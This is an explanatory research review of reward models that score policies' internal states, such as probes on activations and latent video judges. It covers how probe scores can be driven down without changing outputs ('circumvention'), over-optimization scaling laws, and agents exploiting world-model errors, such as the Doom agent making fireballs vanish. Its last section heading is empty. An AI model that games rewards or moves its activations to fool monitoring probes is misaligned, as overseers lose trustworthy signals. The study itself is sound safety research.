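# Can AI policies exploit reward models that score internal states instead of outputs?

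## How a reward model can score internal states, and how a policy can move the score

A reward model is a neural network that gives a numerical score to the text, video or actions that another model produces. Developers use it in reinforcement learning, where the model being trained, called the policy, makes many attempts at a task. Each attempt receives a score, and training adjusts the policy's weights (its internal parameters) so that high-scoring attempts become more common.

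Reward models exist because people are slow. During training a policy produces responses in enormous numbers, and, as *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes, human ratings of all of them in real time would cost too much. So developers collect a limited set of human judgements, usually comparisons between two outputs, and fit a reward model that imitates them. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, give the standard objective, the Bradley–Terry loss. For a preferred output A and a rejected output B it is

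loss = −log σ( R(A) − R(B) ),

where R is the reward model's score and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss shrinks as the preferred output's score pulls ahead. Once the fit is good enough, the reward model replaces the people and the policy trains against it alone.

A reward model usually scores a finished output, which a person could also read or watch. Some newer reward models instead score a vector of numbers from inside the policy, or from a stage of its work that nobody looks at. People cannot read these vectors, and training may push them to values that earn a high score while the behaviour stays the same or gets worse. How easily that can happen depends on how the reward model is connected to the policy, which the phrase "scoring internal states" doesn't specify.

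### Latent states and probes

A latent state is a vector of numbers inside a model or between its stages. Video generators offer a concrete case. Those in this literature begin with random noise in a compressed space and remove the noise over a series of steps; a separate network, the decoder, then expands the clean result into frames. Mi, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Video Generation Models Are Good Latent Reward Models*, write the partly cleaned latent as

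xₜ = (1 − t)·x₀ + t·x₁,

with x₀ the latent of the finished video, x₁ pure noise, and t between 0 and 1. At t = 0.8 the vector is mostly noise. A person would get nothing from it, yet Mi and colleagues could fit a network that predicts from such vectors whether annotators will approve of the motion. A learned scorer of this sort, whose input is a latent state and not a finished output, is a latent reward model.

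In a language model the latent state has its own name, activation. Text enters the model as tokens (words or fragments of words) and passes through a stack of layers, and at every layer each token has a vector, typically thousands of numbers long. A probe is a small classifier, often linear, that reads a concept such as harmfulness from these vectors. Libon and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, use the form

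z(h) = w·h + b,

where h is the activation at one layer and one token, w is a list of weights, b is a constant, and a positive z signals the unwanted property. To fit it they take completions that already carry a label, harmful or benign, run the model over them, record the activations, and look for the w and b that put the two groups on opposite sides of a plane. Every token inherits the label of its completion. They also try probes with curved boundaries, and sets of several probes that flag a token when any one of them fires. A still simpler recipe subtracts the average activation without the concept from the average activation with it, and scores a new activation by how far it extends along that direction.

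The usual measure of a probe is AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random positive example above a random negative one; 0.5 is what random guessing would score. If the model is trained further after the probe is fitted, two measurements are needed. Original-probe accuracy is how well the existing probe still detects the concept in the trained model, and refitted-probe accuracy is how well a new probe, fitted after that training, detects it. If the original probe's accuracy is low and the refitted probe's is high, the concept is still present in the model but the original probe no longer detects it.

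### What developers gain from scoring states

The most obvious benefit of scoring internal states is that it takes less computation. Before a finished video can be scored, the generator has to complete its denoising and the decoder has to expand every frame. If gradients (the derivatives that show which way to move each weight) are to pass from the score back to the generator, they must go through the decoder too. Mi and colleagues report that this frequently exceeds the processors' memory. *Euphonium* (2026), another method for training video generators, scores latents for the same reason. In language, the grader takes the most computation. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, wanted to reward factual accuracy, which otherwise requires a large model with web search to check each claim. They had such a grader label a sample of text, then fitted probes that imitate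 its labels with far less computation.

Internal states also allow feedback at every step. A finished output gets a single score at the end, so training has to determine which of many steps earned it. Mi and colleagues argue that a video's structure and motion take shape early in denoising, so a reward at the last steps only refines surface detail. A probe on a language model can score each token. Liu and colleagues, reviewing reward models that grade reasoning step by step, find that the finer signal helps in search and selection but is often noisier. They also find that in reinforcement learning such models may suffer severe reward hacking, in which the policy collects reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage.

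The most interesting argument for scoring internal states is that they may contain signals missing from the output. Prasad and colleagues point to evidence that a model can track a concept in its activations even when it cannot describe the concept accurately. Libon and colleagues worry that training on outputs rewards responses that look aligned, so a capable model might learn only to look aligned. They suggest that superficial compliance could be harder to achieve if the objective applies to the model's internals. This conjecture is important because the training that shapes the internals also affects the evidence anyone would use to judge whether it worked.

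### Whose states the judge reads

Every neural reward model computes with activations. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton built theirs from GPT-3 language models with an added scalar head, a last layer that turns the network's final activations into one number. Those activations are the reward model's own, and the policy can influence them only by writing text. *Activation Reward Models for Few-Shot Model Alignment* (2025) describes a reward model that also grades finished text, despite its name. Its developers steer a model's attention heads with a handful of labelled examples, and the reward is the probability that this model answers "Yes" when asked whether a response meets a criterion.

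Exploitation depends on whose internal states the reward model scores, and on whether the policy can change those states other than through its output. Experiments so far have used four arrangements.

In the video case, the policy is a generator that produces a latent vector, and the judge scores that vector before it is decoded. Mi and colleagues run the generator down to a randomly chosen noise level without tracking gradients, take one more denoising step with gradients, score the result, and send the gradient of the score back through that step into the generator's weights. Su, Han and colleagues (2026) saw a generator's videos collapse under such training, and in *CORE* they explain why these scores are so easy to move. The latent is continuous, so a small change in a single channel can shift the score, whereas a text policy has to swap whole tokens. The judge also scores the latent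 without a decoder in between, and the path from the score to the generator's weights is short. In the *CORE* design, the judge shares layers with the generator, so one update changes both the latent and the features the judge uses to score it. Failures are also hard to notice, because nobody decodes the noisy intermediate latents to look at them.

An attached score comes from a probe on the policy's own activations, and gradients flow through the score into the policy. Libon and colleagues have the policy write a completion, score each token's activation, and minimize max(0, 1 + z(h)), which is zero once the probe's reading, z(h), is −1 or lower. To preserve general ability, they add a KL penalty on ordinary instruction-following exchanges, which penalizes the policy for moving its output distribution away from a reference model's. The probe loss directly trains the weights beneath the probe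 to produce activations that the probe classifies as benign, and the weights can change in this way without altering a word of the completion.

A detached score uses the same probe on the same activations, but it enters training only as a reward number, with no gradient passing through it. The policy update can reflect that one completion earned more than another, but it includes no derivative showing how the activations would have to change to earn more.

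Finally, a frozen copy of a whole model can read the policy's output and supply the activations. In Prasad and colleagues' setup, the policy writes text, the original model from before training reads it, and the probes run on the original model's activations. They note that the model supplying the activations need not be related to the policy. Once the text is written, the policy's weights don't affect the scored vector.

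A fixed probe, which is easily confused with a frozen copy, keeps the same weights w and b while the model it reads keeps changing. Libon and colleagues call such probes "frozen", but the activations they score come from the current policy. The alternative they test is to update the probe for some steps after every change to the policy, using the original completions and labels but recomputing the activations with the current policy.

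### Two ways to move a score

A single derivative separates these cases. Let π(τ) be the probability that the policy produces output τ, and s(τ) the score of that output. The expected score is the sum of π(τ)·s(τ) over all outputs. If both factors depend on the policy's weights, the product rule gives two terms:

∇E[s] = E[ s(τ)·∇log π(τ) ] + E[ ∇s(τ) ].

Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, give the version for a probe that reads an output token by token. Write zₜ for the probe's reading at token t, ρ for a function that turns the reading into a cost, and γ for a discount, at most 1, on later tokens. The gradient of the expected cost C for a prompt x is

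∇C = E[ Σₜ γᵗ⁻¹·ρ(zₜ)·∇log π(τ|x) ] + E[ Σₜ γᵗ⁻¹·ρ′(zₜ)·∇zₜ ].

The sampling term, on the left of the plus sign, changes which outputs the policy produces, while the term on the right changes an output's score without changing the output.

If a policy can write only two replies to a prompt, each with probability one half, and a probe gives reply A a harm score of 3 and reply B a harm score of 1, the expected score is 2. Training can lower the expected score to 1 by making the policy always write reply B, which users would notice. Training can also lower it to 1 by shifting the activations on reply A until the probe scores that reply 1 as well. The probabilities don't change in this case, so users would still receive reply A half the time.

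The right-hand term can still be useful. The layers that produce the activation on one token also help determine the next token, so training pressure on a representation can change what the model goes on to write. Libon and colleagues rely on this effect. But the term also creates a shortcut, which the optimizer can take just by following the gradient that lowers the loss. Fel and colleagues call the result "circumvention" rather than "obfuscation" because they do not want to imply that backpropagation has intentions.

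Detaching the score removes the right-hand term by making the training program treat the probe's reading as a constant when it takes derivatives. The sampling term still changes the policy's weights, including many below the probe, and the program recomputes the activations with the new weights at the next update. The same sentence can therefore receive a different score from one step to the next. No derivative of the score directs this drift, but nothing prevents it. The policy's text can also change the score. What a language model writes early in a response alters its activations at every later position, so if a preamble happens to lower the probe's reading on the sentences that follow, the sampling term will make that preamble more common. Fel and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which policies came to evade a detector under either kind of training.

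With a frozen copy, zₜ depends on the policy's weights only through the text. For a fixed text, ∇zₜ is therefore zero, and if the probe also stays the same, the text gets the same score at the end of training as at the start.

| Arrangement | Where the scored state comes from | Can the score of an identical output change during training? |
|---|---|---|
| Latent as product | The generator's output before decoding | Only if the judge changes or shares weights with the generator |
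| Attached score | The policy's own activations | Yes, and the gradient drives the change |
| Detached score | The policy's own activations | Yes, as a side effect of other updates |
| Frozen copy | An unchanging model that rereads the output | No, if the probe stays fixed |

### Over-optimization

Even when the score for a given output is fixed, it can still mislead, because the policy chooses the output. This problem is older than latent reward models, and the best measurements of it come from models that score finished text. Over-optimization is the stage of training when the score holds or rises while true quality falls.

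Measuring how a proxy reward diverges from true quality requires assessing true quality throughout training, which would be very expensive with human raters. In 2022, Gao and colleagues instead used a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model, which labelled 100,000 comparisons. They trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on most of those labels, trained policies against the proxies, and scored the results with the gold model. As training continued, the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and then fell.

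They plotted the gold score R against d, the square root of the KL divergence between the trained policy and the initial one, a measure of how far the distribution of outputs had moved. Two curves fitted well:

R(d) = d·(α − β·d) for best-of-n sampling,

R(d) = d·(α − β·log d) for reinforcement learning.

Best-of-n sampling draws n outputs and keeps the one the proxy scores highest. The constants α and β depend on the proxy; α sets the early gains and β the later losses. The curves imply that the gold score under best-of-n peaks at distance d = α/2β and returns to its starting value at twice that distance, and that under reinforcement learning it returns to its starting value at about 2.7 times the peak distance. With larger proxies and more data, the decline came at a greater distance. A KL penalty held the policy at a shorter distance, with much the same effect as stopping early, but did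 not improve the trade-off. Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may be sensitive to training settings.

Best-of-n doesn't train the policy or pass gradients through the judge, so selection alone was enough to produce the decline. Detaching the score or using a frozen copy therefore prevents exploitation through the judge's gradients, but selection among outputs can still cause it.

Gao and colleagues attribute the downturn in the gold score mainly to extremal Goodhart, named after the adage that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. Optimization moves the outputs outside the region that the proxy's training data covered, and a pattern that held inside the region fails there. In their example, longer answers were always better in the data, so the proxy learns to favour length and keeps favouring it past the point where more words help. The Wasserstein paper on robust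 training from human feedback adds that the error depends on the decision itself, since optimization determines where the reward model must extrapolate. Random error would not cause the same downturn. If the proxy equals true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise, selecting for a higher proxy score still raises quality, though more slowly, by Var(quality)/(Var(quality) + Var(noise)) for each unit of proxy score.

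Methods that train directly on preference pairs, with no separate reward model, show the same pattern. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), the reinforcement-learning curve also fits the rate at which GPT-4 preferred the trained model's answers. Gao and colleagues had found no clean law for the amount of preference data, but *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) provides one. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K, the achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as √min(log M, K). Beyond K ≈ log M, the comparisons contain no more information for further optimization to use, so doubling the useful budget requires roughly squaring the number of comparisons. Experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons fitted this form closely.

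Optimizing an imperfect proxy does not always reduce true reward, however. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the simplest counterexample, a proxy that equals true reward plus a constant. The constant makes every score wrong but leaves the ranking unchanged, so picking the best of n samples does no harm, however large n is. Whether optimization does harm depends on whether the proxy's errors fall on the samples that optimization favors.

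### A probe that is perfect on its data

For judges of internal states, a model with two numbers shows how errors come to lie there. Suppose that an activation has two coordinates, h₁ and h₂. In all the training data they are equal and lie between −1 and 1, and true quality is h₁. A developer fits the probe

score = 0.5·h₁ + 0.5·h₂.

The probe's score equals h₁ wherever h₁ = h₂, so the probe is perfect on the training data and on any held-out data of the same kind. The state (0, 4) has a quality of 0, but its score is 2, twice the highest value in the data. This state is off-manifold, meaning it lies outside the region that the judge's training data covered.

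A more careful fit would not have helped. On the data, a·h₁ + (1 − a)·h₂ equals h₁ for every a, so infinitely many probes fit equally well. At (0, 4), however, their scores are 4·(1 − a), which is 0 for a = 1, 2 for a = 0.5 and 4 for a = 0. The usual tie-breaker, a preference for small weights, selects a = 0.5, which is the flawed probe. Prasad and colleagues argue that simple probes are safer than large reward models because they can express fewer of the functions that fit limited data. Simplicity can reduce the ambiguity, but this probe is about as simple as a probe can be and is still ambiguous, because the ambiguity comes from the data. Real activations have thousands of coordinates, and many combinations of them may never vary in a developer's labelled examples.

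Whether training reaches the bad state depends on the policy's structure. The score rises equally fast with h₁ and h₂, so if the policy could change both equally easily, the state would move up the diagonal and quality would rise with the score. If instead h₁ = θ₁ and h₂ = 3·θ₂, where θ₁ and θ₂ are weights in the policy, gradient ascent moves h₂ nine times as fast as h₁. Starting from (0, 0), the state reaches (0.4, 3.6), with a score of 2 and a quality of 0.4. Over-optimization in the strict sense occurs if raising h₂ by one unit also lowers h₁ by half a unit, because that step raises the score by 0.25 and lowers quality by 0.5.

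The arrangements give different results on this example. A generator whose product is the latent can emit (0, 4). If the score is attached and the policy's later layers ignore h₂, then h₂ has no influence on the next word, but the gradient through the score still raises it. The score climbs to 2, while the output does not change and the KL divergence from the initial policy stays at zero. A KL penalty on outputs, the standard safeguard, therefore does nothing to limit this change, and a plot like that of Gao and colleagues would place the policy at its starting point. If the score is detached, weights that affect only h₂ receive no gradient, because the sampling term depends on them only through the probabilities of outputs. Then h₂ can move only through weights that also affect the text.

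Refitting the probe works here if the new data include the right example. A single state at (0, 4), correctly labeled as quality 0, gives 4·(1 − a) = 0, so a = 1 and the probe becomes correct everywhere. But someone has to supply that label, and when states have thousands of coordinates, correcting the probe in one direction leaves others that the policy can exploit.

With a frozen copy, the policy can affect the scored state only through the text it writes. This protects the score if no text the policy can write makes the copy produce a state like (0, 4). If such a text exists and the policy samples it even occasionally, the sampling term will make it more frequent, as it would a good answer. Text is discrete, so it can reach far fewer states than a video latent can, but there are still too many possible strings to check them all. For this reason, Prasad and colleagues use a frozen copy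 and also multiply the probe's reward by separate scores for legibility and for staying on topic, so that a strange string that scores high on the probe gets little reward.

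## Agents trained inside a learned simulation

Researchers in games and robotics trained policies on scores computed from latent states long before anyone rewarded a language model through a probe. Practising in the real environment is slow, and with robots it can be dangerous. So the policy, usually called an agent in this literature, practises in a world model, a network trained on recordings of that environment. Given a latent state and an action, the world model predicts the next latent state and the reward. In some games, it predicts whether the episode has ended instead of the reward. The policy's return (its total reward over a sequence) is therefore computed entirely from predicted latent states.

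These researchers can also measure success independently, using a game's score or whether a robot closed the drawer. An independent measure is much harder to get for a property like harmfulness. At any point in training, the researchers can run the policy in the real environment and compare the return it earns with the return the world model predicts. The gap shows how wrong the world model was about that policy.

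### From an observation to an imagined return

DreamerV3, which Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, applied to more than 150 tasks, is a standard example. An encoder compresses the current observation, such as a video frame, into a latent z. A recurrent network keeps a running summary h of what has happened so far and updates it after every action a:

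hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, zₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁).

During imagined practice, the agent receives no new frames, so another network, the dynamics predictor, estimates the next latent from h alone. A reward head computes a reward from h and this estimated latent, and the policy chooses its next action from the same two vectors. This loop repeats for 16 steps, and then a critic network estimates the reward still to come. Training then makes actions with better-than-expected returns more likely, but no gradient flows back through the score in this update.

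The predicted reward can be wrong because the reward head is wrong, or because the latent it reads has drifted away from the one a real frame would have produced. *Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models* (2026) bounds the sum of the two errors. Write ẑ for the imagined latent and z for the true one after the same actions, r̂ for the reward head and r for the true reward. Then

|r̂(ẑ) − r(z)| ≤ L·‖ẑ − z‖ + ε,

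where L limits how fast the reward head's output can change with its input, and ε is its largest error on true latents. If L is 1, ε is 0.05 and the latent drifts by 0.1 per step, the bound is 0.15 after one step and 1.65 after sixteen. An almost perfect reward head can therefore give bad scores late in a sequence. Some of this error is harmless. *On Training in Imagination* (2026) shows that noise in the reward which averages to zero leaves the policy's gradient correct on average. The dangerous errors are those that lean in one direction, because the policy can learn to collect them.

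### The Doom experiment of 2018

*World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) gave an early and clear demonstration. In its task, taken from the video game Doom, the player has to dodge fireballs that monsters shoot from across a room. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100, and an average of 750 over 100 attempts counts as solving the task.

Ha and Schmidhuber recorded 10,000 attempts by a policy that acted at random, and trained one network to compress each frame into 64 numbers. They then trained a recurrent network to predict the next compressed frame and whether the player would die. In this simulation, the predictions of death alone determined a policy's score. Their own policy was a linear map with 1,088 parameters, which chose an action based on the compressed frame and the recurrent network's hidden state. They trained it entirely in the simulation, with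 an evolutionary search that needs only the final score of each attempt.

In early runs, the policy learned to move in ways that kept the simulated monsters from firing and made fireballs vanish as they began to form, neither of which is possible in Doom itself. Ha and Schmidhuber point out that the policy received the simulation's full hidden state, as if a player could read the game engine's memory, so it could search efficiently for actions that changed this state in its favour. No gradient passed from the score through the world model, so selecting among policies was enough to produce the exploit.

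Their remedy was randomness. The recurrent network outputs a probability distribution over the next latent, and a setting called temperature controls how widely the simulation samples from it. They trained policies at five temperatures and tested each in the real game, averaging over 100 attempts:

| Temperature | Score in the simulation | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
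| 0.50 | 2060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |

A policy that acts at random survives about 210 steps in the real game, so the policies with nearly perfect simulated scores were slightly worse than random. The result in the top row is only partly due to the policy. The predicted distribution is a mixture of several separate bell curves, and a fireball appears only if sampling jumps to the right one. At a temperature of 0.1 this almost never happens, whatever the policy does. Raising the temperature made fireballs appear again. It also made tricks less reliable, because a policy that depends on steering the hidden state along a narrow path fails when each step varies slightly.

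With too much randomness, simulated fireballs moved unpredictably, and the policy sometimes died for no reason it could have learned from. At a temperature of 1.30, the real score was well below the best, although it also varied much less. The simulated score falls with each increase in temperature in the table, while the real score peaks at 1.15, so Ha and Schmidhuber needed the real game to choose a temperature.

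### Limiting the damage

Later systems mostly try to keep the policy in situations where the world model is accurate. DreamerV3 starts each imagined sequence from a recorded real observation and stops after 16 steps, so the latents have little time to drift. It also keeps acting in the real environment and retraining the world model on the results. This helps because the errors that the policy exploits lead it to states the old data didn't cover, where the real environment supplies the correct outcome. A fixed simulator lacks this correction, and it fails most often on the states that a changed policy visits, according to the survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026).

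Short sequences can be enough to keep predicted returns close to actual returns when the task is simple. *Dream-MPC* (2026) describes a planner that looks a few steps ahead in latent space and replans after every action. On a task where it had to swing up a two-jointed pendulum, its predicted and actual returns differed little over three seeds with ten test episodes each. The paper attributes this to the short horizon and constant replanning, and cautions that its models of other environments may be less accurate.

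If the policy cannot collect new data at all, the world model's errors stay in place for as long as training runs. The usual defence is then to subtract a penalty where the world model is unsure. Rafailov, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning from Images with Latent Space Models*, adapted an earlier method, MOPO, to latent states. It replaces the predicted reward r̂ with

r̃ = r̂ − λ·u,

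where u measures uncertainty about the next state and λ sets the weight. With λ = 1, MOPO comes with a guarantee if

u ≥ D·r_max/(1 − γ),

where D is the largest difference between the probabilities that the true and the learned dynamics assign to any event. The fraction is the most reward that any policy could collect in the whole future, with r_max the largest reward for one step and γ the discount on later steps. A penalty this large covers the worst that a wrong prediction can do, so the penalized return is never higher than the real one. It is also severe. If r_max is 1, γ is 0.99 and D is only 0.02, the penalty is at least 2, twice the largest reward a single step can give.

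Computing D requires knowing the true dynamics, so Rafailov and colleagues instead trained an ensemble of networks to predict the next latent from the same inputs, and used their disagreement as u. Networks fitted to the same data tend to agree where the data were plentiful and disagree elsewhere. The method matched or beat earlier ones on four simulated tasks and on a drawer-closing task with a real robot. But with disagreement in place of D, the guarantee holds only to the extent that disagreement tracks the actual error.

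Disagreement within an ensemble of predictors may not reveal when a Dreamer-style world model is wrong. In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) trained such models on four simulated control tasks, with five runs per task. They let each trained policy act inside the learned model for 50 steps, then executed the same actions in the simulator and found that the predicted rewards were systematically too high. When a sequence began in an unfamiliar state, disagreement among five predictors started high but quickly fell to the level seen in familiar states, even as the predicted body positions moved further from the true ones.

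Berger and colleagues attribute the overestimated rewards to imagined sequences drifting back towards regions of latent space that the training data covered well, whether or not the actions would lead there. In these tasks, the policy seems to perform well and earn high rewards in those regions. The evidence for the drift comes from two-dimensional projections of the latents, and Berger and colleagues present it as an observation that still needs a formal account. When real observations corrected the latent at every step, the predicted rewards were accurate, so the reward head worked and the drift caused the overestimate.

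The imagined latents here resemble the judge's training data, but they represent a situation the robot isn't in. A check for unusual latents would not flag them, and a penalty based on disagreement would shrink as the error grew.

Another defence is to restrict the policy's behaviour directly. *DiWA* (Chandra, Nematollahi and colleagues, 2025) rewards a robot policy with a classifier that reads an imagined latent and estimates the probability that the task has succeeded. The paper warns that a policy can exploit subtle errors in the world model, and adds a term that keeps the policy close to the version first trained on demonstrations. *Dream to Remember* (2026) reuses the classifier but ends an imagined sequence once the classifier's confidence passes 0.90, so that the policy can't keep collecting reward after finishing the task. The paper fits no latent reward model for a second world model,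 which was not accurate enough to optimize a policy inside it.

Dreamer 4, described in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025), combines several of these measures. It learned Minecraft from a fixed set of recordings and practised only inside its world model. During this practice, the world model and reward head were frozen, and a KL penalty pulled the policy towards a frozen copy of its initial version. Half of the sequences in the training mix showed a player completing a task. The developers left these out when fitting the dynamics, because a model trained mostly on successes tends to predict success. *GroundedDream* (2026) reports the same bias in robotics, where two world models overestimated success rates, most of all for weak policies.

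Dreamer 4 made an iron pickaxe in 29% of 1,000 hour-long episodes in the real game and found diamonds in 0.7%. A policy that started from a pretrained vision-language model and imitated the same recordings made the pickaxe in 11%. Training inside the simulation also improved on Dreamer 4's own imitation policy. So a policy can gain real skill from a latent reward model that is never corrected, at least when a penalty keeps the policy close to human play.

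### Imagined and real return compared

*Counterfactual Debugging the World Model Transfer Gap* (Li, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured how the gap between two published world models and the simulators they imitate grows with the length of the sequence. On the game Pong, over 48 seeds, DIAMOND, which generates images, overestimated the return by 0.6 points after 100 steps and by 23.9 points after 2,000, in a game where a perfect result is 21. LeWM, a latent model, was also too optimistic. On a robot task with a cube, it predicted success in 21 of 23 episodes that failed.

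A few wrongly predicted steps caused most of the error in the world model's returns. In one Pong sequence, DIAMOND let the ball slip past the opponent, which gave the policy a point it would not have scored in the real game. Li and colleagues replaced predicted transitions with real ones until the world model predicted the real outcome. In the 14 Pong sequences where predicted and real returns differed after 100 steps, this took an average of 2.7 replacements when they chose the steps with the largest effect on the return, and 6.0 when they chose the steps with the largest image errors. Average prediction accuracy is therefore a weak guide to whether a world model's returns can be trusted.

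These comparisons don't follow a policy while it trains. *Learning in Dreams, Winning in Reality* (Kieto, 2026) does, in a battle game where two teams of five heroes fight over three lanes. The policy trained only on games simulated by a world model, which ran for 1,400 time steps, compared with 16 in DreamerV3. After every update, an evaluator played 60 real games per side. The world model predicts positions, health and other readable quantities, so this is a milder case than one with opaque latents.

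Measurements inside the simulation still did not reveal the exploitation. Two runs repeatedly climbed to about 30 wins in 60 real games and then dropped to between zero and eight within four to six updates. During the collapse, the imagined reward correlated with real wins at only 0.23, and no other quantity measured in the simulation tracked them either. Kills and deaths in the real games correlated with wins at 0.84 and 0.82, because the policy was learning to stop fighting. The simulation over-rewarded safely gathered experience and the reward penalized deaths, so avoiding fights appeared to be a good strategy. The world model also erred in the policy's favour, predicting 1.79 times as many fallen towers as really fell in the policy's own games, although its predicted rate had been right on its training data.

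Kieto then retrained the world model continuously on the policy's latest real games, which raised the win rate from 33.7% to 53.0%. Dropping the death penalty and adding a KL penalty towards the best policy so far raised it to 70.2% (421 of 600 games, on seeds not used in any decision). In a controlled comparison from the same starting policy, the agent won 58.2% of games after training in the retrained world model and 49.0% after training in the old one. In an ablation with one seed per variant, the KL penalty alone prevented the collapse. The penalty works here, unlike with an attached score, because the policy can reach the scored states only through its actions.

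The policy won only from one side of a lopsided map, and the opponent's own policy wins every game from that side. The policy's style also reflected gaps in the simulation. The retrained world model produced only 17% as many stuns as the real game, and a stun preceded 7% of the policy's kills, compared with 26% of the opponent's. Real games never supplied a gradient, but the project played about 46,000 of them, mostly to decide which version of the policy to keep.

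## A video generator trained against a latent reward model

A video generator outputs the latents that the reward model scores, so any change to the generator's weights can directly change them, whereas a policy in a learned simulation can influence the scored latents only through its actions. Mi and colleagues trained a generator against a latent reward model and got videos that people preferred. Su and colleagues trained a smaller generator in a similar way and got videos that blurred or stopped moving while their scores stayed high. The results differed even though both groups used versions of Wan2.1, an open video generator, and tried to keep it close to real videos.

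### Denoising and the cost of decoding

A video diffusion model follows the mixtures xₜ = (1 − t)·x₀ + t·x₁ from pure noise at t = 1 down to the clean latent at t = 0. On this path the latent changes at a constant rate, x₁ − x₀, known as the velocity. The generator is a large transformer network that receives xₜ, the noise level and the text prompt, and predicts the velocity v. One denoising step subtracts a small multiple of that prediction:

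xₜ₋Δ = xₜ − Δ·v.

Suppose one coordinate of the latent is 2 in the clean video and −1 in the noise. At t = 0.8 its value is −0.4, and its velocity is −3. A step of Δ = 0.1 takes it to −0.1, which is exactly its value in the mixture at t = 0.7. A real generator's predictions are rough at first, because heavy noise is compatible with almost any video, so it takes many short steps and makes a new prediction after each one. Mi and colleagues use 40 steps.

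Pretraining uses the same formula. Developers mix the latent of a real video with random noise, have the generator predict the velocity, and penalize the squared error. This flow-matching loss is also the usual regularizer during reward training, because it pulls the generator back towards real videos.

Sending a gradient through the decoder takes a lot of memory because the training program has to store the intermediate values of every layer the gradient crosses. Mi and colleagues ran out of memory when they tried it with all 81 frames of a video. Decoding and scoring only the first frame needed 55 gigabytes and 72 seconds per update. Scoring the latent of the whole video needed more memory, 67 gigabytes, but took only 51 seconds per update and covered the motion, which a single frame can't show.

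Other groups report larger savings against full decoding. *VELR* (2026) scores video latents with several reward models at once. It cuts memory use by up to 150 gigabytes and, in the best case, needs only 12.4% of the memory the standard method uses. For still images, *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports half the peak memory of a leading model that scores decoded images.

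### A judge built from the generator

Latent reward models were used for images before video. *Diffusion Model as a Noise-Aware Latent Reward Model for Step-Level Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2025) reused the features of an image diffusion model to score partly denoised latents, and trained the generator on preferences at individual denoising steps. The reward model was not very accurate. In later tests by Liu and colleagues, its larger version agreed with human choices on 61.7% of image pairs, averaged over four benchmarks, where guessing would give 50%. For video, *DOLLAR* (Ding, Jin and colleagues, 2025) fitted a latent reward model guided by a reward model that scores finished frames. The latent model supplied gradients even when the original reward model could not.

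Mi and colleagues built the reward model for their method, PRFL (CVPR Findings Track, 2026), from the video generator itself. A generator has to process latents at every noise level, so its features should remain informative at levels where a reward model trained on clean frames becomes erratic. They used the first eight of the 40 transformer blocks in the 14-billion-parameter version of Wan2.1. An attention layer condenses the features from all frames and positions into one vector, and a small network turns that vector into a score.

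For training data, they collected about 31,000 portrait videos and gave the generator the first frame and caption of each. Professional annotators rated the generated videos for physical plausibility and deformed bodies. A video counted as good if it was acceptable on both and bad if it failed on both. The rest were excluded, leaving about 24,000 videos. The judge learned to predict these labels from latents at random noise levels and reached 84.2% accuracy on held-out videos. VideoAlign, which judges finished videos and had not trained on these labels, reached 78.8%.

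The filtering gives clean labels, but it limits the judge's training data to clear successes and clear failures of one generator. On videos from two other generators, HunyuanVideo and Veo3, the judge's accuracy was 74.4%, compared with 85.6% for a judge trained on videos from those generators. It did worst on nearly clean latents (70%) and best on very noisy ones (81%). Mi and colleagues think that clean latents contain fine textures and artifacts typical of a particular generator, which the judge had learned to rely on, while heavy noise leaves only the coarse structure. This could be a problem for reward training, because training gradually makes the generator different from the one that supplied the judge's data.

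PRFL's main defence is its anchor, a flow-matching update on real videos that alternates with each update on the reward. Training also ended fairly early, after roughly 800 updates (one pass over about 24,000 examples in batches of 30).

Independent measurements mostly improved. The motion score, which the public benchmark VBench calls dynamic degree, is the percentage of videos with enough movement between frames not to count as static. It rose from 68.06 to 76.39 on 72 VBench prompts and from 22 to 68 on 100 of Mi and colleagues' own prompts. On a test of human anatomy, the share of frames without a detected anomaly rose from 74% to 90%. Motion smoothness and subject consistency changed by little more than a point. Thirty people also compared videos for 25 prompts, and PRFL came out ahead of all three other training methods across 2,250 comparisons.

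A second group, Li, Liang and colleagues (2026), also found a gain when they used PRFL as a baseline in *Sample-Adaptive Latent Rewards for Uncertainty-Guided Diffusion Post-Training*. The same 14-billion-parameter generator had a total VBench score of 0.8248 with PRFL training and 0.8092 without it. A policy can therefore get better at its task by training against a fixed reward model that scores latents, at least for a while.

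One result in the PRFL paper counts against the argument that reward should be applied in the early denoising steps, where motion takes shape. When Mi and colleagues rewarded only the first third of denoising, the motion score on VBench fell to 48.61, well below the untrained model's. Rewarding only the middle third gave 76.39, as good as rewarding all of it. Motion may be decided in the early latents, but scores on them predicted the finished video's motion poorly.

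### What happened against a fixed judge

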